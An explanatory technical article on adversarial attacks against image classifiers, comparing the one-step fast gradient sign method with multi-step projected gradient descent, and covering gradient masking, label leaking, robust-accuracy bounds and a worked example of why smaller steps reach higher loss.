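# Projected gradient descent with random restarts versus the fast gradient sign method: why many steps beat one, and when one step is enough

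## The problem both attacks try to solve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a change too faint for a person to notice makes a neural network classify a photograph of a dog as a truck. Two common methods for finding such inputs are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which changes every input value at once in a single step. PGD takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls back any change that has gone over the limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described this multi-step variant in 2016. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from random starting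 points and argued that it comes close to the best any attack can do with gradients alone. Both methods try to solve the same optimisation problem, and most of their differences follow from the shape of that problem.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one score for each of K classes. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in many experiments in this field, has ten classes (aeroplane, cat, truck and so on). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so x has 3,072 entries. The softmax function turns the scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

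The loss L measures how badly that answer fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p_y on the correct class:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

A model that gives the correct class a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.05, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The loss alone doesn't always determine whether the answer is right. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. A loss above 2.30 means that it has less than a tenth, so some other class must have more and the answer is wrong. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. Attacks still try to increase the loss because it changes continuously with the input, whereas the predicted class changes only in jumps and so doesn't indicate which way to move the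 input.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, to find out how to adjust the parameters. An attack leaves θ alone and uses the gradient with respect to x. For a CIFAR-10 image that is a list of 3,072 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one input value goes up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for cross-entropy:

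∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i (the sum runs over the wrong classes i)

A small step along this gradient lowers the correct class's score and raises the others, especially those of the most likely wrong classes. But when the model is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and all the other p_i are close to zero, so the whole gradient is too, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein show a model for which nearly every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero, and PGD had little success against it. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, was enough to make the attack work. Gradient masking is the general name for cases where adversarial examples exist but the gradients fail to lead the attack to them.

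Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently. A network is a sequence of simple layers. The forward pass works through them in order and stores the intermediate results, and the backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer in reverse. In training, the backward pass computes the derivatives for the parameters along the way. Continuing it to the first layer's input gives the derivatives for all 3,072 image values at once. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take another 3,072 forward passes.

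Both attacks require white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends granting the attacker this access by default, following the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A model that truly withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

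### What the attacker may change

Write δ for the change to the image. The attack then looks for

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single entry of δ. The condition limits each input value separately and puts no limit on how many of them change. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the ℓ∞ ball is the set of all inputs within it (a box, in spite of the name). For images there is one more condition, which Croce and Hein include in their statement of the problem: every value must stay within the valid pixel range.

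Digital images usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore allows each value to change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can fall only to 0. All 3,072 values can change at once, and a person often still sees no difference. Even counting only whole levels, most values have 17 options, so the number of different images in the box can be nearly 3,800 digits long, far too many to check one by one.

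The 8/255 budget is a convention. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses it for CIFAR-10 and uses 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either black or white, Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3 of the full range. They also point out that a budget above half the range makes no sense, because an attacker could then turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier could label correctly.

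Real attackers have no reason to stay inside such a box, so Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited. They argue that it is still worth using because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

Trying random perturbations is unlikely to work when few of them cause a failure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack therefore needs a direction to search in, which the gradient supplies. But the gradient describes only the area close to the point where the attacker computes it.

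That would be enough if the loss were a concave function of δ, shaped like a dome, because any point from which no small move leads upwards would then be the highest point. But *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the maximisation as non-concave for most modern classes of model. Many networks use ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are piecewise affine, which means that they change at a constant rate within each region of input space, and the rate changes at the border between regions. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such a function may have local maxima, saddle points and local minima. Within each region, the cross-entropy loss curves upwards, unlike a dome, so its peaks lie on the borders between regions or on the boundary of the box.

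Suppose the loss along some line through the box has two peaks, with values of 0.6 and 2.6, and a dip between them. A gradient method that starts on the slope of the lower peak climbs to 0.6 and stays there, because every small move from that point lowers the loss. The model still assigns the correct class a probability of 55%, so the attack has failed. At the higher peak that probability would have been 7%, and the model would have been wrong. The method cannot detect the higher peak from the gradient at the lower one.

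Finding the true maximum with certainty is possible in principle but usually impractical. Deciding whether any point in the box changes a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and the worst-case running time of exact algorithms grows exponentially with the size of the network. Gradient attacks are faster but don't guarantee finding the maximum.

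How much an attack loses by reaching a local maximum instead of the global one is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues expected the maximization problem to be intractable, but on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they found many widely separated local maxima with nearly the same loss. Where that holds, an attack loses little by ending at a lower peak. This is an unproven observation about particular networks, though, and they allow that gradient methods may miss isolated peaks with much higher loss.

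### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. True robust accuracy is the share for which no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, the definition used in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). The measured value is never lower than the true one, because the inputs that survive an attack include every truly robust input plus an unknown number that the attack missed. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check by running the model on it. When an attack fails, the input may be robust, or the attack may have stopped at the wrong local maximum of the loss. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that a failed attack on a defence does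 not guarantee that no adversarial examples exist within the budget, and that a stronger attack may find some.

The uncertainty disappears only when robust accuracy is zero. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unchanged images and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. An attack succeeded on every image that the network had classified correctly, so no better attack could lower the figure.

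For models with some resistance, the published robust accuracy depends on who ran the attack. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench later adopted. In all but one case, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. A CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one by Pang and colleagues went from 31.4% to 0.00%. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but hardly a drop of 31 points. The models date from 2020 or earlier and were just as vulnerable when they were published as when they were re-tested.

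A lower bound has to come from somewhere else. Verification algorithms try to prove, for one input at a time, that nothing in the box changes the answer, and certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which they succeed. De Palma gives both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
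|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a 10-step PGD attack | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Trained to be provable | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, with at most 600 seconds of computing time for each, so the figures in each pair are not exactly comparable. They still narrow the true value to within about a point for the second network, but for the first it could be anywhere from 0 to 41.62%. The zero means only that the verifier proved nothing in the time it had, not that the network is weak. The narrower range comes with a loss of 23 points of ordinary accuracy, and many networks have no such range available. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard cases often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. For most models, the result of an attack is therefore the only estimate available.

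### The same problem inside training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current parameters. Mądry and colleagues put it in the form of a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attack. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it reduces the loss at the worst point in the box. In practice the two alternate. The training program attacks a batch of images using the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. It has to run the attack again for the next batch because the model has changed.

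If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on it. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum. The loss that an attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as De Palma writes, so training against a weak attack may minimize a loss that is well below the worst case. The model can then learn to handle the points this attack finds but remain vulnerable elsewhere in the box.

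### Counting the cost

A natural way to measure the compute both attacks use is to count gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through the model for one input. FGSM uses one gradient evaluation per image, while PGD uses one for every step of every run, and each restart is a complete new run from another random point. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, FGSM takes 10,000 gradient evaluations, and PGD with 20 steps and 10 starts takes two million if no run stops early.

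Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because it runs the attack again every time an image is used. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, so each use of an image took seven gradient evaluations to build the adversarial example and one to update the parameters, compared with one in total for ordinary training.

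## What a single gradient step finds and misses

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves every input value by the full perturbation budget without checking whether the gradient changes along the way. If the loss is linear inside the ℓ∞ ball, no other step of that size increases the loss more. If the loss curves sharply, the step can miss nearby adversarial examples or even lower the loss.

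### The best step for a linear loss

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image x, and n for the number of input values. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_nδ_n

The right-hand side is the linear approximation of the loss. The attacker wants to make it as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, and its limits don't depend on the other entries, so the attacker can choose each one separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|, and no allowed value adds more. The best change is therefore

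δ = ε · sign(g)

FGSM moves each input value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|), or ε‖g‖₁. This step reaches the exact maximum of the approximation within the box of allowed changes, at one of the box's corners. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that it requires only one call to backpropagation. If a value leaves the valid pixel range, the program clips it to the nearest valid value. The result is still the exact maximum over the valid inputs, because each value still has its own separate interval.

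The sign step ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries, but it raises the linear approximation of the loss as much as possible when each input value can change by at most ε. Suppose an input has three values, the gradient is g = (3, −1, 0.5), and ε = 0.1. The sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the approximation by 0.45. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, is roughly (0.1, −0.033, 0.017). It raises the approximation by only 0.34 because it changes the second and third values by much less than the limit allows. The proportional step would be best if the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

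### How many small changes add up

The gain ε‖g‖₁ is a sum over all input values, so it can be large even when ε is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A sign step shifts that output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is

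(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Each value contributes only about 0.0003, but all the contributions have the same sign, so they add up. If the output is the log-odds of the correct class in a two-class model, a shift of 0.96 lowers the probability of that class from 70% to 47%, so the model predicts the other class.

Random noise of the same size changes the output far less than the sign step does. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically shifts by about 0.017. The sign step shifts it by √3,072, or about 55, times as much. For the same reason, noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM adversarial examples, compared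 with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

The shift also grows with the size of the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so with the same mean weight the shift would be 49 times as large. Models with more inputs often have smaller weights, but if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of input values, the shift would still be seven times as large.

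### The linear hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. This explanation is now known as the linear hypothesis. Before FGSM, researchers had speculated that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Designers want networks to behave almost linearly because it makes them easier to train. ReLU units are linear on either side of zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Designers even tune sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, to operate mostly in their nearly linear middle. If the hypothesis is right, an attack designed for a linear model should also work on a network.

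"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first tests FGSM on logistic regression, a two-class linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for this model, even though the loss is curved, because the loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum. The loss always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class, so the best direction is the same everywhere. With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to be exact, because one change usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once.

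On all ten MNIST digits, with the same ε, FGSM caused an error rate of 99.9% in a softmax classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% in a maxout network. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values caused an error rate of 87.15% in a convolutional maxout network.

Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence for the hypothesis, but the evidence is indirect. A budget of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10, and the networks had no defence. An attack can also succeed when the linear approximation is poor, as long as the loss rises enough to change the prediction.

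FGSM soon proved limited on larger photographs. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation images and budgets from 2 to 128 pixel levels out of 255. At the smallest budget, FGSM cut accuracy roughly in half. Accuracy stayed about the same up to a budget of 32, then fell slowly towards zero at 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable to people too. If the loss had been linear, each longer step would have raised it further and pushed more images over the decision boundary. Multi-step attacks reduced accuracy much more at small budgets.

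*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports results for both attacks at a budget of 16. On 1,000 images, FGSM caused error rates of 62% to 70% in four ImageNet networks. The iterative version, which moves one pixel level per step, caused error rates of 73% to 79%. One step therefore found most of the errors that the iterative version found, but its error rate was 4 to 13 percentage points lower, depending on the network.

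### When the step goes too far

The next term in the expansion of the loss explains how a larger budget can fail to help. Let s = sign(g), and let H be the Hessian, the n-by-n table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input changes. The gain from an FGSM step is then approximately

L(x + εs) − L(x) ≈ ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

The first term is the gain that FGSM maximises. The second measures how the slope changes along the step. If sᵀHs is positive, the loss gets steeper along the way and the step gains more than the linear approximation predicts. If it is negative, the slope weakens and may reverse. Because the second term grows with the square of ε, it matters more as ε increases.

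Suppose ‖g‖₁ = 50 and sᵀHs = −4,000. At ε = 8/255 the first term is +1.57 and the second is −1.97, so the step lowers the loss by 0.40 and makes the model more confident in the correct class. According to the formula, a shorter step in the same direction would raise the loss, by at most 0.31 at ε = ‖g‖₁/4,000 = 0.0125, or about 3 pixel levels. A step more than twice that long lowers the loss below its starting value.

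In a ReLU network, the cross-entropy loss curves upwards within each linear region, so the Hessian at the original image can't make the formula's second term negative. The slope can still fall abruptly at the borders between regions, and the exact gain includes these drops because it is the slope along s added up over the whole path from x to x + εs. "Negative curvature" in such a network therefore means that the slope falls on average over the step, whatever the Hessian is at the starting point.

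Measurements of the curvature differ in sign. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that standard ReLU networks develop local convexity during training, which would make the second term positive. The loss would then be highest at a corner of the box, although FGSM may pick the wrong one. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026) studies attacks on quantum classifiers and reports that the loss is concave along the gradient at the scale of ε. A step therefore gains less than the linear prediction, and the shortfall is largest in the direction of the gradient. These are very different kinds of model, and neither result establishes what an FGSM step will do on another one.

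Local linearity can also be measured without computing derivatives. *SORA* (2026) describes a penalty called ELLE, introduced by Rocamora and colleagues in 2024. ELLE picks two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the value given by linear interpolation from the losses at the other two. The squared difference is zero if the loss is linear along that line. This needs only three forward passes, but the random lines may miss curvature concentrated in the direction an attack takes.

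### Tests of the linear hypothesis

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity hypothesis directly. Their algorithm follows a straight line through the input space of a ReLU network and finds every point where the line enters a new linear region. They applied it to lines from test images to their FGSM versions, choosing cases where the network changed its answer. The lines crossed many regions, whereas each would have stayed in one region if the network were linear between the two images. In one set of results for normally trained networks, lines in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as lines in a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so there were many exceptions to this tendency.

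A linear approximation can still be useful across many regions, since neighbouring regions may have nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the hypothesis needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average error of more than 250%, which is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the number of regions. Yet FGSM had succeeded on all of these lines. The gain depends only on the slope in the direction of the step, which can stay positive on average while the rest of the gradient changes completely.

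Theory gives more support to the hypothesis, at least for networks that nobody has trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)]

Here k is the number of hidden units, ψ is a fixed non-linear function, the weights w are random, and each a is +1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the network's prediction. The input has d entries and length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size.

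In their argument, the output f(x) and its gradient both have magnitude about 1 with high probability. The Hessian is much smaller, around 1/√d up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. For d = 3,072, the input has length about 55, so a step of length 1 is under 2% of it. This estimate omits the constants in the precise theorem.

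A lemma in the same paper bounds the error of the linear approximation. If the approximation predicts that a step will change the output by η, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's reach. The step therefore achieves at least 90% of the predicted effect if the gradient varies by at most 10%. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured a variation of 250%, at which the bound no longer guarantees any effect, although the step may still work.

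The theorems cover networks with smooth activation functions and ReLU networks with enough hidden units, provided in both cases that the number of units doesn't grow exponentially with d. They apply to a step proportional to the gradient and limited in Euclidean length, so they don't directly cover FGSM's sign step. Bubeck and colleagues also note that some trained networks resist one-step attacks but not multi-step ones, and say that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

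Trained networks with some robustness seem to fall between these two results. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) measured how much the gradient changes inside the ℓ∞ ball for robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, using budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. The gradient changed very little in random directions but more along its own direction, because small deviations accumulated over the path. The average change was nearly the same for both datasets, even though ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many values. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir conclude that such models are almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples lie. They also suspect that the network is less linear around images that are hard to attack, which are the ones where a better attack would make a difference.

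The two sets of measurements can be reconciled. Melamed and colleagues used models that already had some robustness, and Sotoudeh and Thakur had found that robust training left networks with up to five times fewer linear regions along a line. Ordinary networks are less linear but usually have so many adversarial examples nearby that even an inaccurate single step reaches one. This also fits the view of Salvatore and colleagues, who call the linear theory foundational but say that it does not easily explain why iterative attacks beat single-step ones.

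### Gradient masking

FGSM may fail on a model because of gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes as one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective until someone breaks it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several forms: the gradient may be too small or too noisy, it may point the wrong way, or the Hessian may be so badly conditioned that the gradient is of little use.

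*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes masking that a defence causes by design from masking that a network learns in training. Designed masking may come from an operation with no derivative or from a random transformation of each input. Masking can also appear without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two networks for voting data that became so confident in training that their computed gradients were zero, as in Croce and Hein's example. Neither FGSM nor PGD can move from a point where the whole gradient is zero.

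Learned masking can defeat FGSM while leaving iterative attacks almost as strong as before. The best-known early case is in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, in which Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of ordinary images and one-step adversarial examples. They used a variant of FGSM called the least-likely-class attack. It finds the class to which the model gives the lowest probability and takes one sign step that lowers the loss for that class, so that the model becomes more likely to choose it. The iterative version repeats this in steps of one pixel level, ten times for a budget of 8. The accuracies were:

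| Training | Least-likely-class attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary | Iterative | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| On one-step examples | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| On one-step examples | Iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At ε = 8, the training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the 77.6% on unchanged images. Under the iterative version, it raised accuracy only from 1.8% to 3.0%, so almost all of the apparent robustness was specific to one-step attacks. Against the iterative version of ordinary FGSM, the specially trained network's accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised the ordinary network's accuracy under the one-step attack from 27.2% to 29.5%, because the single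 step went too far.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same network to find out why. Training against a one-step attack aims for a low loss at the end of the step. One way to get there is to become robust throughout the box. Another is to bend the loss near each image, so that the linear approximation sends the attack to a harmless point. They compared one-step and iterative attacks on 1,000 images and found three signs of the second:

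- The loss that the one-step attack reached, as a share of what the iterative attack reached, fell from 19% in an ordinary network to 7% in the specially trained one.
- The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.
- The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the attack had not failed because the gradient was vanishing.

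The training seems to have made the curvature term in the second-order formula more negative while leaving the slope at the starting point steep. Plots of the loss around individual images also show sharp curvature near the starting point.

Adversarial examples from other networks gave further evidence. Tramèr and colleagues tested the one-step attack against the specially trained network at a budget of 16/256. The error rate was 26.6% when they computed the attack on that network itself and 36.3% when they computed it on an undefended network, Inception v4. An attacker with full access did worse than one using a different model's gradients, which should not happen if the model's own gradients are informative.

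One-step examples made on a network with one-step adversarial training are also weak against other networks. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with FGSM images. Its accuracy was 16.2% when the images came from another undefended network and 31.6% when they came from a network with one-step training. Na and colleagues suggest that this training turns the gradient towards weaker adversarial examples.

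Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking even when nobody knows the true robust accuracy. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several properties to expect of a model with useful gradients. White-box attacks should succeed more often than examples transferred from a similar substitute model, gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones, a larger perturbation budget should raise the success rate, and an unbounded attack should always succeed. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied the gradient-free test to kernel methods, which fall outside deep learning, and found masking in one of the models it tested. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are good. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists masking as an evolving problem and finds no single procedure that covers every kind of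 model.

### Label leaking

Another weakness of FGSM is that its perturbations can reveal the correct label to a model trained on FGSM examples. FGSM needs a label to compute the gradient, and that label is usually the true one. The same image would generally get a different pattern of pluses and minuses if its label were different, so a model that sees enough of these patterns in training can learn to infer the label from them. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking.

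An ImageNet network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of unchanged images correctly, but 88.7% of images after an FGSM attack with ε = 8. The higher accuracy on attacked images was the sign that FGSM's perturbation was leaking the true label. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack instead did worse on attacked images, as expected, scoring 77.3% on unchanged images and 73.4% on attacked ones. That attack never uses the true label, so its perturbation can't leak it in the same way.

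A label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies a version of the same image made without it. By this test, the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels, at ε = 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, so the adversarial error rate stayed above the error rate on clean images for most values of ε, and the leaking had gone unnoticed.

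Label leaking also disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack, presumably because its perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. They advise against measuring robustness with true-label FGSM and recommend that one-step tests use the model's most likely class instead.

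## Why many small steps reach higher loss

A sign step is a good move only while the gradient used to choose it stays accurate, so PGD follows each gradient for a short distance and then computes a new one. This lets it change direction when the slope changes, which FGSM cannot do with its single step.

### The algorithm

Besides the perturbation budget ε, PGD has three settings: the step size α, which is how far one step moves each input value, the number of steps K, and the starting point. Write δ for the change made so far. Each step then does the following:

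1. Run the model forwards and backwards on x + δ to get the gradient g of the loss at that point.
2. Add α to every entry of δ where g is positive, and subtract α where g is negative.
3. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Clip every value of x + δ to the valid pixel range.

Each step computes the gradient g once and then replaces δ with clip(δ + α · sign(g)). The gradient evaluation accounts for nearly all the computation.

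The clipping is the "projection" in the method's name. Projecting a point means replacing it with the nearest allowed point, which the program can do one value at a time because the box limits each value separately. For example, suppose a red value starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 pixel levels. If its gradient entry stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there because clipping cancels every further step. If the entry turns negative after two steps, the value goes back from 124 to 122 and continues down, whereas FGSM would have moved it straight to 128.

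The word "descent" is misleading because the attack increases the loss. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that the name is still commonly used. Mądry and colleagues justify it by describing the attack as descent on the negative loss.

Kurakin and colleagues called their version the basic iterative method, and it starts at the original image. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) breaks well-known attacks into interchangeable components and finds that PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in first moving the input to a random point in the ball. But the name PGD is also used for attacks that start at the original image, as in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025).

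Implementations also differ in when they stop. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three software libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) runs all K steps without checking whether an earlier step has already fooled the model. A step can lower the loss, so a program that checks only the last point may miss an adversarial example from an earlier step.

### A worked example with two inputs

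A loss with only two inputs is enough to show the difference. Let

L = δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − 1.5δ₁δ₂, with both δ₁ and δ₂ between −1 and 1

The gradient is (1 − 1.5δ₂, 0.2 − 1.5δ₁). At the starting point (0, 0), the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM goes to (1, 1), where the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is lower than at the start.

The second-order formula for the gain of an FGSM step gives the same number. With ε = 1, ‖g‖₁ = 1.2 and sᵀHs = −3, the gain is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

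FGSM goes wrong on δ₂. Raising δ₂ helps slightly at the start, when its gradient entry is 0.2. But that entry depends on δ₁ and has fallen to −1.3 by the time δ₁ reaches 1. PGD with α = 0.25 detects the change after one step:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point after the step | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.206 |
| 2 | (0.625, −0.175) | (0.5, 0) | 0.500 |
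| 3 | (1, −0.55) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.981 |
| 4 | (1.375, −0.925) | (1, −0.5) | 1.650 |
| 5 | (1.75, −1.3) | (1, −0.75) | 1.975 |
| 6 | (2.125, −1.3) | (1, −1) | 2.300 |

The first step moves δ₂ in the wrong direction, as FGSM does, but only by 0.25. The second gradient has a negative entry for δ₂, and δ₂ decreases from then on. In steps 5 and 6, clipping holds δ₁ at 1 while δ₂ continues to −1.

The final loss of 2.3 is the maximum in the box. With one input fixed, the loss is linear in the other, so its highest value is at a corner. The other three corners have losses of 0.7, −0.3 and −2.7.

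PGD reached a higher loss than FGSM here only because a gradient entry changed sign. If every entry had kept its sign, K steps of ε/K from the original input would have ended at the same point as FGSM, with K gradient computations instead of one. The extra steps are therefore useful to the extent that signs change inside the ball.

### How the error shrinks with the number of steps

A general argument explains why shorter steps are safer. Suppose the loss is smooth in the following sense: if no input value moves by more than r, the entries of the gradient change by at most βr in total. The constant β is a limit on the curvature. For a step d from a point z where the gradient is g, it follows that

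|L(z + d) − L(z) − g·d| ≤ ½β‖d‖∞²

The left-hand side is the error of the linear approximation. The bound follows from how much the slope can change along the step. After a fraction t of the step, the slope has changed by at most tβ‖d‖∞², and the average of t over the whole step is ½.

FGSM takes one step of size ε, so its error can be as large as ½βε². A run of K steps, each of size ε/K, covers the same distance. Each step has an error of at most ½β(ε/K)², and the K errors add up to at most

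K × ½β(ε/K)² = ½βε²/K

The worst-case error of a step grows with the square of its length. Halving the step length cuts each error to a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error halves. Likewise, ten steps have a tenth of FGSM's worst-case error. This holds only if each step uses a new gradient, because dividing the FGSM step into ten parts with the same gradient would change nothing.

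If g₀, g₁ and so on are the gradients that the run computes, the total gain satisfies

L(end) − L(start) ≥ (ε/K) · (‖g₀‖₁ + … + ‖g_(K−1)‖₁) − ½βε²/K

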